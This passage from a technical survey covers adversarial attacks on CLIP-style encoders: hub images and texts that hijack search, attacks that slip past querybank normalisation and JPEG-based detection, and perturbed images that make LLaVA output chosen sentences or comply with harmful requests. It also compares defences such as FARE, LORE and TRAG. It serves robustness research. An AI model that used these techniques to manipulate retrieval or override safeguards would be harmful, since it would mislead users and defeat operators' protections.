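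Rearranging embeddings can create a related problem among labels. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) closed CLIP's modality gap by shifting images and texts towards each other. The shift raises some labels' scores more than others', as Sharma and Saxena also found, and predictions then concentrate on those labels. Across ten datasets, the rank correlation between a label's expected gain in score and the number of images assigned to it averaged 0.74.

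#### Adversarial hubs

An attacker can turn an ordinary picture into a hub by moving its embedding towards the mean of many queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues did this on MS-COCO with a perturbation budget of 16/255, estimating the mean from 100 random captions. They added one attacked picture at a time to a collection of 5,000 and searched it with 25,000 captions. The table shows results averaged over 100 such pictures for each encoder.

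| Encoder | Correct picture first, no hub | Correct picture first, with hub | Hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| OpenCLIP transformer | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

On ImageBind, an adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. A hub takes up only one place in the list, so it mostly affects the top result. The correct image was among the first ten for 79.8% of captions, down from 81.0%.

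The similarities in ImageBind show why one picture can match so many captions. A picture and its own caption have an average similarity of 0.31, while a picture placed at the centre of the captions would average 0.45 with all of them. The attacked pictures reached 0.39, so they typically outscored the correct answer. The modality gap makes the attack easier by keeping the similarity of genuine pairs low.

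The gap gives no such advantage when the query is also a picture, because pictures are fairly similar to each other. In a search of 200 bird photographs, hubs ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the encoder, and in the top ten for 67% to 91%.

The attack works far better when it targets the centre itself rather than a typical caption. When Zhang, Suya and colleagues aimed at the single most central caption instead of the mean, the success rate on ImageBind fell from 85.1% to 11.8%. If ImageBind's captions are arranged like CLIP's embeddings, this fits Levi and Gilboa's finding that CLIP's embeddings lie in a thin shell around an almost empty centre. Success also depends on which queries are used to estimate the centre. Hubs made from video descriptions ranked first for 35.8% of the MS-COCO captions, but hubs made from descriptions of birds did so for only 4.8%.

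Adversarial hubs transfer less reliably than attacks on a single label. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested hubs on each of the four encoders, using the other three as surrogates. Hubs ranked first for about 77% of captions on ImageBind and 76% on OpenCLIP's transformer, but for at most 0.2% on AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP's ResNet. They failed on the ResNet even though AudioCLIP was among the surrogates and single-label attacks had transferred between those two about 90% of the time. A hub needs a more precise position in the embedding space because it has to outrank thousands of pictures for many queries at once.

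#### Corrections for natural hubs

Search engines can correct for natural hubs by lowering the scores of items that are similar to everything. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested a standard method, querybank normalisation, which keeps a bank of typical queries. If an item comes first for any query in the bank, the method replaces its similarity $s$ to a new query with

$$\frac{\exp(\beta s)}{\sum_i\exp(\beta p_i)}$$

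where $p_i$ are its highest similarities to queries in the bank and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. An item with many high similarities gets a large denominator and so a lower score.

An attacker can avoid much of this correction by targeting only queries about one subject. Zhang, Suya and colleagues made some hubs for captions that contain a particular word, and others for clusters of captions with similar embeddings. The table shows how often each kind of hub ranked first for the captions it targeted.

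| Hub targets | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Captions with a chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| A cluster of similar captions | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The correction works very well against hubs that target all queries but hardly at all against hubs that target a cluster. A cluster hub is similar to only a few of the queries in a general bank, so it resembles a picture that is relevant to one subject. These hubs also attract few unrelated queries. Before the correction, cluster hubs ranked first for 8.6% of all captions and word hubs for 0.2%.

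Even against general hubs, the protection depends on how much computation the search engine does. It has to recalculate the correction whenever someone adds a picture, or new hubs go unnoticed until the next update. With a faster version that uses a smaller bank, hubs still ranked first for 3.3% of captions and among the first ten for 45.2%.

### One text for many images

Texts can be hubs too. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, searched for one text that is similar to as many images as possible. The ideal embedding is the mean of the normalised image embeddings, which is easy to calculate. Finding words that produce it is hard because text, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. They trained a model to turn embeddings back into text, then improved its output by replacing one token at a time.

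For CLIP ViT-B/32, the result begins with "today color photo", followed by a string of unrelated fragments. It scored higher than human-written captions for 78.6% of MS-COCO test pictures. Its average cosine similarity to the pictures was about 0.34, compared with 0.30 for the human captions. On nocaps, a dataset not used in the search, it scored higher than the human captions for 71.1% of pictures.

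Deguchi and colleagues found such texts for ten encoders, and better encoders were no less vulnerable. The text for one of the strongest encoders scored higher than human captions on 90.0% of MS-COCO pictures but only 41.1% of nocaps pictures, so its success depended partly on the kind of pictures used in the search.

Adding the text once to a collection of captions lowered the share of pictures whose first result was correct. The drop ranged from 4.6 to 29.3 percentage points across five encoders on MS-COCO, and was largest for the encoder that had been the most accurate. A randomly chosen caption had no such effect. Accuracy for ViT-B/32 fell from 50.5% to 44.2%, a much smaller drop than adversarial hub images caused on similar encoders, perhaps because words give an attacker less control over the embedding.

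During the search, the text's embedding left the region of ordinary texts and moved towards the centre of the image embeddings. Hub texts therefore seem to work by crossing the modality gap. The words "photo" or "photographer" appear in the hub texts of several encoders, which suggests that hub texts also exploit common phrases in the training captions. Unlike a perturbed picture, a hub text looks strange to a reader, and a language model could flag it as unnatural. Deguchi and colleagues warn that such a filter would take a lot of computation to run on every text and could also remove genuine captions full of technical terms or new words.

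## Training encoders to resist perturbations

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to train networks as well as to attack them. Their method, adversarial training, nests one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The inner search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that most raises the loss on image $x$. The outer correction then adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on that perturbed image. Each correction changes which perturbations work, so training repeats the search for every batch. A thorough search would take too long, so researchers use about two to ten gradient steps per image and save the more thorough AutoAttack for the final test.

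Adversarial fine-tuning starts from an encoder that already works well. For CLIP, researchers usually keep the text encoder fixed and train the image encoder for a few epochs (passes through the training data). Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that two epochs on ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

### TeCoA and FARE

Mao and colleagues introduced the first such method for CLIP, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. It uses ImageNet's class labels as texts. If $c_k$ is the text embedding of label $k$ and $y$ is the correct label, the loss is

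$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),c_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),c_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The inner search makes the correct label less probable, and the outer correction makes it more probable again.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this approach. The loss uses only a thousand fixed texts, so training can distort the embeddings in ways that preserve their match with those texts but worsen their match with others. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an embedding, so training can change that length freely. This can affect the many chatbots that use the embedding without normalising it.

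Their own method, FARE (2024), uses no labels or texts. It compares the perturbed image's embedding with the one that the original CLIP encoder, $f_0$, gives the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The inner search perturbs the image to move its embedding as far as it can from the original one, and the outer step updates the encoder to reduce that distance. The unchanged image is also within the perturbation budget, so a low loss means that clean images nearly keep their old embeddings. A downstream system can then switch to the new encoder without retraining.

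Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small shift in the embedding has a limited effect on its similarity to any text $t$:

$$\big|\cos(f_\theta(x),t)-\cos(f_0(x),t)\big|\le\min\Big(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|f_\theta(x)\|}\Big)\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|$$

Suppose the original embedding has a length of 20 before normalisation and fine-tuning shifts it by 2. The theorem then limits the change in any similarity to 2/20 × 2 = 0.2. The true limit is about 0.1, because a shift of 2 can turn a vector of length 20 by at most 5.7 degrees. Both figures are large compared with the gaps between CLIP's similarities for competing labels. If "cat" beats "dog" by 0.02, the formula guarantees that order only for shifts below 0.1, or 0.5% of the vector's length, because both similarities can change. The theorem shows why a lower loss helps, but it does not guarantee that any particular label will stay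 the same.

The next table gives average accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets for the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. The attack combined the first two parts of AutoAttack.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
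| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage was clean accuracy, where it led TeCoA by about seven points at both training budgets. Their accuracy under attack was similar, except that TeCoA did better when both encoders were trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255.

### FARE inside a chatbot

Schlarmann and colleagues put these encoders into LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and changed nothing else. They scored its descriptions of COCO photographs with CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people. With the original CLIP encoder, an attack at 2/255 reduced the score from 115.5 to 4.0. Under the same attack, the score fell from 109.9 to 53.6 with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, and from 98.4 to 44.2 with the corresponding TeCoA encoder.

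They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, testing six sentences on 25 images each. With perturbations of up to 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder and none against the fine-tuned ones. At 4/255, three attempts succeeded against the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and none against the one trained at 4/255. A much shorter search for perturbations succeeded far less often, so relying on it would have made LLaVA look safer than it was.

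A third test tried to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests by showing it perturbed pictures. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 requests when the picture was unperturbed and 24 when the perturbation budget was 16/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the count rose only from 13 to 15. At a budget of 64/255, it reached 23, compared with 36 for the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

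The new encoders made LLaVA somewhat worse on ordinary pictures. When asked whether a given object was in the picture, it had an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms) of 84.5 with the original encoder. The score fell to 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255.

FARE became the standard baseline after these results. Most newer methods either use richer texts than class labels in the inner search for perturbations or control more closely how the embedding may move during training.

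### Training with richer text

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured how the inner searches change ordinary CLIP embeddings. Clean ImageNet pictures had an average similarity of 0.29 to their labels and 0.31 to detailed captions. TeCoA's search lowered the similarity to 0.12 for labels, but only to 0.20 for captions. The perturbed pictures still matched much of their captions, so training on them does little to make the encoder protect anything besides the label.

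Waseda and colleagues' method, QT-AFT, adds a second term to FARE's loss. A vision-language model first writes a caption of about 50 words for each training picture. The inner search then pushes the picture's embedding away from both its original position and the caption's embedding, and the outer correction pulls it back toward both. They compared captions with labels on CLIP ViT-B/16, using a perturbation budget of 4/255 for training and testing, and ran the full AutoAttack on 1,000 pictures per dataset.

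| Training on ImageNet | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | 16 other datasets: clean | 16 other datasets: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 32.8% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.6% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE with labels added | 58.0% | 26.9% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE with captions added (QT-AFT) | 51.9% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Adding labels to FARE raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by seven points but hardly changed it on other datasets. Adding captions instead raised it on the other datasets and hardly changed it on ImageNet. Since the two methods differ only in the text they use, this is good evidence that encoders overfit to their training labels. Shuffling the words in the captions lowered robust accuracy on the other datasets from 25.8% to 24.0%. Removing the nouns lowered it to 23.2%, but raised it from 14.6% to 20.8% on a dataset of textures, whose labels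 are adjectives.

On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT's average robust accuracy was slightly lower than FARE's (24.7% versus 25.5%), but it is higher if the PCAM dataset is excluded (24.3% versus 23.5%). PCAM has two classes of medical image, and FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, which is close to what an encoder that always gave the same answer would score.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in training on labels. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), perturbed images that fool CLIP when it compares them with simple texts may not fool it when the texts are richer, and training on such images makes the encoder less robust. The paper instead builds the perturbations from more detailed descriptions, after filtering out invented content.

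Dong and colleagues add broader categories instead of longer descriptions. They found that TeCoA and FARE encoders are less robust to attacks on a broad category, such as "equine", than to attacks on a specific one within it, such as "horse". Perturbations aimed at the broader category also fooled the encoders about the specific one. Their method therefore runs the inner search for perturbations on several levels of a category tree at once, with less weight on the more general levels. It maps the embeddings into hyperbolic space, where the available room grows rapidly with distance from the centre, and places general categories near the centre and specific ones near the edge. They report that the method outperforms earlier ones on 15 datasets.

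Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tune CLIP on a million image-text pairs from the web instead of a classification dataset. They use CLIP's original contrastive loss and perturb all the images in a batch jointly to make the matching fail. They also add a term that keeps the encoder's embeddings from drifting, which mainly preserved clean accuracy, and one that does the same for its matching probabilities, which mainly improved robustness. They report better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, later trained several methods on the same captioned web images. In that comparison, FARE had higher average accuracy than Xing and colleagues' method on 16 classification datasets, both clean (59.4% against 57.0%) and attacked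 (30.1% against 29.0%). The advantage Xing and colleagues reported may therefore have come more from the data than from the loss.

### Controlling how the embedding moves

FARE's training is unstable at first, as Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found in *LORE*. With large budgets, clean accuracy dropped sharply in the early steps. Adding a fixed penalty for moving clean embeddings preserved clean accuracy only at a high cost in robustness. Their method, LORE, keeps FARE's loss but also sets a limit for each clean image:

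$$\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

A small second network sets the penalty weight for each image that exceeds the limit $\rho$. If the encoder stays within the limit, no similarity between a clean image and a text changes by more than $2\sqrt{\rho}$. A shift of 2 in a vector of length 20 corresponds to $\rho=0.01$, which again gives a bound of 0.2. At $\rho=0.1$, a value that Khodabandeh and colleagues used, the bound rises to 0.63. That is a weak guarantee, so the case for LORE depends on its measured results.

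The limit helped in practice, probably because it kept training away from poor solutions. In theory, it can only make FARE's loss worse, because it only rules out encoders. The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over 13 zero-shot datasets, under the same two-part attack that Schlarmann and colleagues used.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
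|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| LORE, trained at 1/255 | 60.5% | 38.7% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 54.1% | 39.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
| LORE, trained at 2/255 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 29.6% | 10.8% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| LORE, trained at 4/255 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

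LORE did better in every comparison, and its lead in clean accuracy grew from 0.5 points at a training budget of 1/255 to 5.5 points at 4/255. It also worked on DINOv2, which is trained without captions.

LORE limits movement equally in all directions, but not all directions matter equally. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of a perturbed image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one, both with length 1. Cui and colleagues point out that the difference between an image's scores for texts $t_i$ and $t_j$ changes by $(t_i-t_j)^{\top}\Delta$. They compare training methods by the matrix $M$ in the penalty

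$$\Delta^{\top}M\,\Delta$$

When applied to normalised embeddings, FARE penalises movement in every direction equally. A method that preserves the original encoder's label probabilities penalises movement along $t_i-t_j$ in proportion to $p_ip_j$, where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the text embeddings of two labels and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their probabilities. If the original encoder assigns almost all the probability to one label, these products are all close to zero and the penalty is weak.

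Their method, TRAG, obtains the important directions from the text encoder. For each ImageNet label $j$, it calculates the Jacobian $J_j$, which shows how the text embedding would respond to small changes in the label's $n_j$ input tokens. The label's matrix is

$$W_j=\sqrt{J_jJ_j^{\top}/n_j}$$

so the penalty is strongest in the directions in which small changes of meaning move the text embedding most. For each image, TRAG averages these matrices, giving more weight to labels that the original encoder finds similar to the image. It adds the resulting penalty to TeCoA's loss.

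### Where the methods stand

Cui and colleagues compared seven methods on CLIP ViT-B/32, with a budget of 2/255 for both training and testing. They used the same two-part attack throughout, with 20 steps per part. Three of the methods have not come up yet. PMG-AFT adds to TeCoA a penalty for departing from the original encoder's label probabilities, and AGFT replaces the labels with a softened version of those probabilities. TGA-ZSR, from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (2024), makes the encoder keep attending to the parts of a picture that match the text. All seven methods train on ImageNet, so the table reports ImageNet separately from the average of the other 15 datasets.

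| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | 15 other datasets: clean | 15 other datasets: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9% | 0.3% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 55.7% | 23.3% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 61.2% | 32.1% | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| FARE | 56.9% | 23.8% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 70.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| QT-AFT | 55.1% | 24.4% | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| AGFT | 59.9% | 32.8% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
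| TRAG | 71.2% | 41.5% | 58.8% | 34.7% |

TRAG leads on all four measures, but its lead is much smaller on unfamiliar datasets than on ImageNet. Outside ImageNet, it is one point ahead of AGFT under attack and 1.7 points ahead of FARE on clean images. Its choice of directions explains only part of this lead. When Cui and colleagues changed only the penalty, so that it applied equally to all directions, average accuracy over all 16 datasets was 58.7% on clean images and 34.4% under attack, compared with 59.6% and 35.1% for TRAG. Assigning the matrices to the wrong labels gave 58.8% and 34.8%. Most of TRAG's advantage over FARE therefore seems to come from combining a label loss with a limit on movement.

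Papers rank these defenses differently, so it is safer to compare figures only within one experiment. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* reports that TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy was 23.84% higher than FARE's. In Cui and colleagues' tests at 1/255, FARE was one point ahead. In Waseda and colleagues' tests at 4/255, FARE averaged 22.4% on datasets other than ImageNet, and TGA-ZSR averaged 10.3%. The differences probably come from the training data and the attacks. Cui and colleagues' comparison has a weakness, because they designed both AGFT and TRAG.

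Encoders that resist attacks better in classification also do not always resist them better in chatbots. AGFT had resisted attacks better than FARE in classification, but with ViT-L/14 encoders in LLaVA, Cui and colleagues' stronger attack at 2/255 reduced AGFT's COCO captioning score from 102.9 to 38.4, FARE's from 115.7 to 70.1 and TRAG's from 116.2 to 73.5. TRAG did as well as FARE even though its penalty ignores the embedding's length, so preserving the length may matter less than Schlarmann and colleagues expected.

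Other methods connect images and texts differently during training. Cui and colleagues describe one, presented at ICCV in 2025, that matches whole subspaces of image and text embeddings. They tested neither this method nor Dong and colleagues', so it is hard to say how either compares with TRAG.

The methods also work on SigLIP, which many newer systems use. Before fine-tuning, SigLIP ranked a correct caption first for 63.9% of COCO pictures, but for only 0.5% under a projected gradient descent attack at 2/255. After fine-tuning with TRAG, it did so for 59.7% of pictures without the attack and 37.9% under it.

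### What robustness costs

Every fine-tuned encoder in these comparisons lost accuracy on unfamiliar clean images. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, this may be because a robust encoder has to give up the non-robust features that help CLIP recognise things. Developers can adjust how much accuracy is lost by changing the training budget, LORE's $\rho$ or the weight of TRAG's penalty, but none of these settings has removed the trade-off.

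The loss of clean accuracy varies by dataset, so an average may not show a large drop on images unlike the training data. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained their FARE encoder at 2/255, its accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.8% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, but fell from 62.6% to 25.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. TeCoA at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, while its average on the other datasets fell by 13 points.

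Protection fades quickly beyond the training budget. FARE trained at 1/255 kept 35.6% accuracy at that budget but only 1.8% at 4/255. Training at 4/255 raised the latter to 18.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. The 45.2% accuracy on PCAM, which has only two classes, inflates that 18.2% average, and without PCAM it is 15.9%. Training with a larger budget doesn't always help against small perturbations. At 1/255, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 was more accurate than the one trained at 4/255, which had lower clean accuracy to begin with.

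Targeted attacks on chatbots also succeed again at larger budgets. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, repeated the exact-sentence test on LLaVA with ten pictures per sentence. At 4/255, the attack never succeeded against encoders trained at that budget. At 16/255, it succeeded 65% of the time against FARE and 27% against TeCoA. LLaVA's captions were also less relevant with TeCoA, so they suspect that TeCoA did better partly because LLaVA pays less attention to the picture when using it.

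All the pixel results above use the maximum-change norm for both training and testing. An attacker with a Euclidean budget can change a few pixels by far more than 4/255, and the inner search never produces such images, so good results in one norm do not establish robustness in the other. They also do not guarantee resistance to everyday damage such as blur or noise. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that FARE lost a lot of accuracy on images with such damage, whereas LORE did much better and beat the original CLIP on heavily JPEG-compressed images.

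### Adversarial training from scratch

Fine-tuning on ImageNet uses about 1.3 million images, a tiny fraction of CLIP's original training data. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that this small dataset causes much of the overfitting, so they used perturbed images throughout the image encoder's training. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, learned to match perturbed images with captions from DataComp-1B, a web dataset of about a billion image-text pairs. Half of the captions were synthetic. They kept the text encoder, which had already trained on clean data, fixed.

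They reduced the compute needed by starting with small images and few attack steps. The first stage used 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, with two steps of projected gradient descent. Two much shorter stages followed, one at 224 pixels with three steps and one at 336 pixels with four. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. By comparison, fine-tuning a ViT-B/32 with the methods in Cui and colleagues' table took three to seven and a half hours on two consumer graphics cards.

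Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labels, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE, both trained at 4/255. The difference was largest on Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify the exact model of a car, and ΔCLIP kept 88.0% accuracy compared with 12.7% for FARE. In LLaVA, an attack at 4/255 reduced the COCO captioning score from 120.1 to 100.1 with ΔCLIP and from 106.8 to 52.8 with FARE.

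These differences cannot all come from adversarial training on more data. ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14, which is larger than the ViT-L/14 encoders it is compared with, and it uses larger images and a different dataset. An ordinary CLIP trained on another public web dataset also reached 89.6% clean accuracy on Stanford Cars, against 77.9% for OpenAI's, so web data helps with cars even without adversarial training. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not compare ΔCLIP with an ordinary encoder of the same size and data, so how much adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy is unknown. ΔCLIP also did poorly on satellite images, with 37.8% clean accuracy on EuroSAT and 5.0% under attack.

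Even so, the gap is large enough that the poor results of fine-tuned encoders probably don't reflect a fixed limit on CLIP-like encoders. ΔCLIP also made it possible to train LLaVA itself on perturbed pictures. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried this with the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed. With ΔCLIP, the training raised accuracy on a set of questions about pictures from 41.1% to 52.4% under perturbations of 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. The exact-sentence attack at 16/255 then succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

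### Robust text encoders

A robust image encoder does not protect against altered text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extends FARE to CLIP's text encoder. Text is discrete, so the method limits how many characters an attacker may insert, delete or replace. The loss is the squared distance between the trained encoder's embedding of the altered sentence and the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered sentence.

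The inner search for damaging text changes has to test characters one at a time because text has no pixel gradients to follow. A thorough existing attack took 118 seconds per batch of 128 sentences. LEAF, a faster method, takes about three seconds. It tries 50 random positions, keeps the one that does the most damage, and then tries 50 random characters there. Training CLIP ViT-B/32 with LEAF produced almost the same robustness, with 59.8% accuracy under attack compared with 60.2% for the slower method.

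Changing one character can turn a word into another, such as "cat" into "car". Training an encoder to treat the two alike would damage it, so LEAF does not allow changes that create new English words. Training without this rule reduced zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with it reduced accuracy only slightly.

On AG-News, a news topic classification task, LEAF raised ViT-L/14's accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training with randomly chosen characters gave about half of this improvement. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also report better image search and text-to-image generation from misspelled text. Because FARE and LEAF both keep embeddings near their original positions, developers can train the image and text encoders separately and then combine them. Only such combinations resisted attacks on both images and text.

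### Do robust encoders arrange embeddings differently?

Fine-tuning moves the embeddings of clean images far from their original positions. Cui and colleagues measured the average squared distance between each image's original and fine-tuned embeddings on 15 zero-shot datasets. The table converts these distances to cosine similarities. The last column gives the share of the original CLIP's correct answers that remained correct under attack.

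| Encoder | Similarity to original embedding, clean image | Similarity to original embedding, attacked image | Correct answers kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 39.7% |
| TRAG | 0.88 | 0.86 | 46.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 34.5% |
| AGFT | 0.70 | 0.69 | 45.0% |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.67 | 0.65 | 36.7% |

For comparison, two unrelated photographs have an average similarity of 0.47 in the original CLIP. Before any attack, TGA-ZSR moves an image's embedding by about 48 degrees, and FARE moves it by about 23 degrees. The attack then lowers the similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02 but changes many predicted labels, as CLIP's narrow margins suggest it would. These attacks were designed to change labels, so an attack on the embedding itself could probably move it further.

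Staying close to the original embeddings does not predict robustness well. AGFT moves the embeddings much further than FARE does but keeps more correct answers, which supports Cui and colleagues' view that direction matters. However, the distances do not show how the images moved relative to each other. A shift shared by all images would lower their similarity to the original embeddings without necessarily changing any labels.

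Robust encoders also seem to place images closer to the texts that describe them. Khodabandeh and colleagues compared clean images with 150 differently worded descriptions of their classes. Average similarity was higher with FARE than with the original CLIP, and higher still with LORE. This may be because a robust encoder discards fine detail that captions never mention, which would reduce the information imbalance that Schrodi and colleagues blame for the modality gap. But similarity to the correct text does not directly measure the gap, and images may also have moved closer to incorrect texts.

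Robust encoders clearly have measurably different embeddings, but it is much less clear that the new arrangement of embeddings makes them robust. Adversarial training directly reduces how far a perturbation can move an embedding, so the change in arrangement could be a side effect. Salvatore and colleagues linked robustness to lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, but they studied ordinary classifiers, so their result does not settle the question.

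## Defences that leave the encoder unchanged

Adversarial fine-tuning takes extra training and lowers accuracy on clean images. Many researchers therefore keep CLIP's weights unchanged and defend it at test time. They alter the image before encoding it, correct the embedding afterwards, or reject suspicious images. Each method relies on some regularity in attacked images. The embeddings of these images may respond unusually to small changes in the image, a generative model may bring them back to natural data, or they may cluster in a recognisable part of the space.

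Researchers mostly found these regularities in attacks that ignored the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for a perturbation that lacks them, so defences should be evaluated with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. An ordinary white-box attack on a fine-tuned encoder is already adaptive, because the whole defence is in the weights. A test-time defence can give very different results under an adaptive attack than under an ordinary white-box attack on the encoder alone.

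### Compression and altered copies

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including much of an adversarial perturbation. Zhang, Jha and colleagues compressed their attacked images before encoding them. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the share of images that received the target label fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP.

They then repeated the attack with JPEG compression included in the optimisation. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so they used a smooth approximation. After compression, 88% of the new images received the target label on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. On ImageBind, the compressed images matched the target less closely, with an average similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.77 for the original attack without compression. A similarity of 0.40 is enough for zero-shot classification, but an image generator might follow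 the target less often, as BindDiffusion did at a similar level in the query-based attack.

A related defence measures the similarity between an image's embedding and those of slightly altered copies, and rejects the image if the similarity is too low. The table shows these similarities for 100 ImageNet photographs embedded with ImageBind.

| Alteration | Unattacked photograph | Ordinary attack | Attack that includes JPEG |
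|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Random rotation and shift | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Change of colours | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Change of perspective | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The check easily separates ordinary attacks from unattacked photographs. The attack that includes JPEG removes most of the difference, even though it was optimised without the other five alterations. Zhang, Jha and colleagues conclude that this attack defeats the check, because the two ranges of values overlap. That slightly overstates the result, since the averages still differ and they give no detection rates. But an attack optimised with all six alterations would probably be harder to detect.

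Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) combines CLIP's predictions for several flipped and cropped versions of the image. It works fairly well against weak attacks designed without it in mind, but *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that TTE's robust accuracy falls below 10% by a perturbation size of 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255.

### Counterattacks

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, start from nearly the opposite observation. They added random noise $n$ to images and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

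$$r=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

When the noise was small, attacked images moved less than clean ones. They call this false stability and picture the image as trapped in the place where the attack put it. Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), tries to push it out:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure $r$.
2. If $r$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and go no further.
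3. Otherwise, use projected gradient descent to move the embedding as far as possible from its current position, again within 4/255.
4. Combine the perturbations from all steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the result.

The counterattack has no target label, so it can only move the embedding away from its current position, which may bring it nearer to the image's real content. The table gives average results for CLIP on 16 datasets, under a ten-step attack that does not account for the defence.

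| Defence | Clean | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise alone | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| TTE, nine altered copies | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| TTC, two steps | 59.8% | 39.2% | – |
| TTC, five steps | 56.0% | – | 20.6% |

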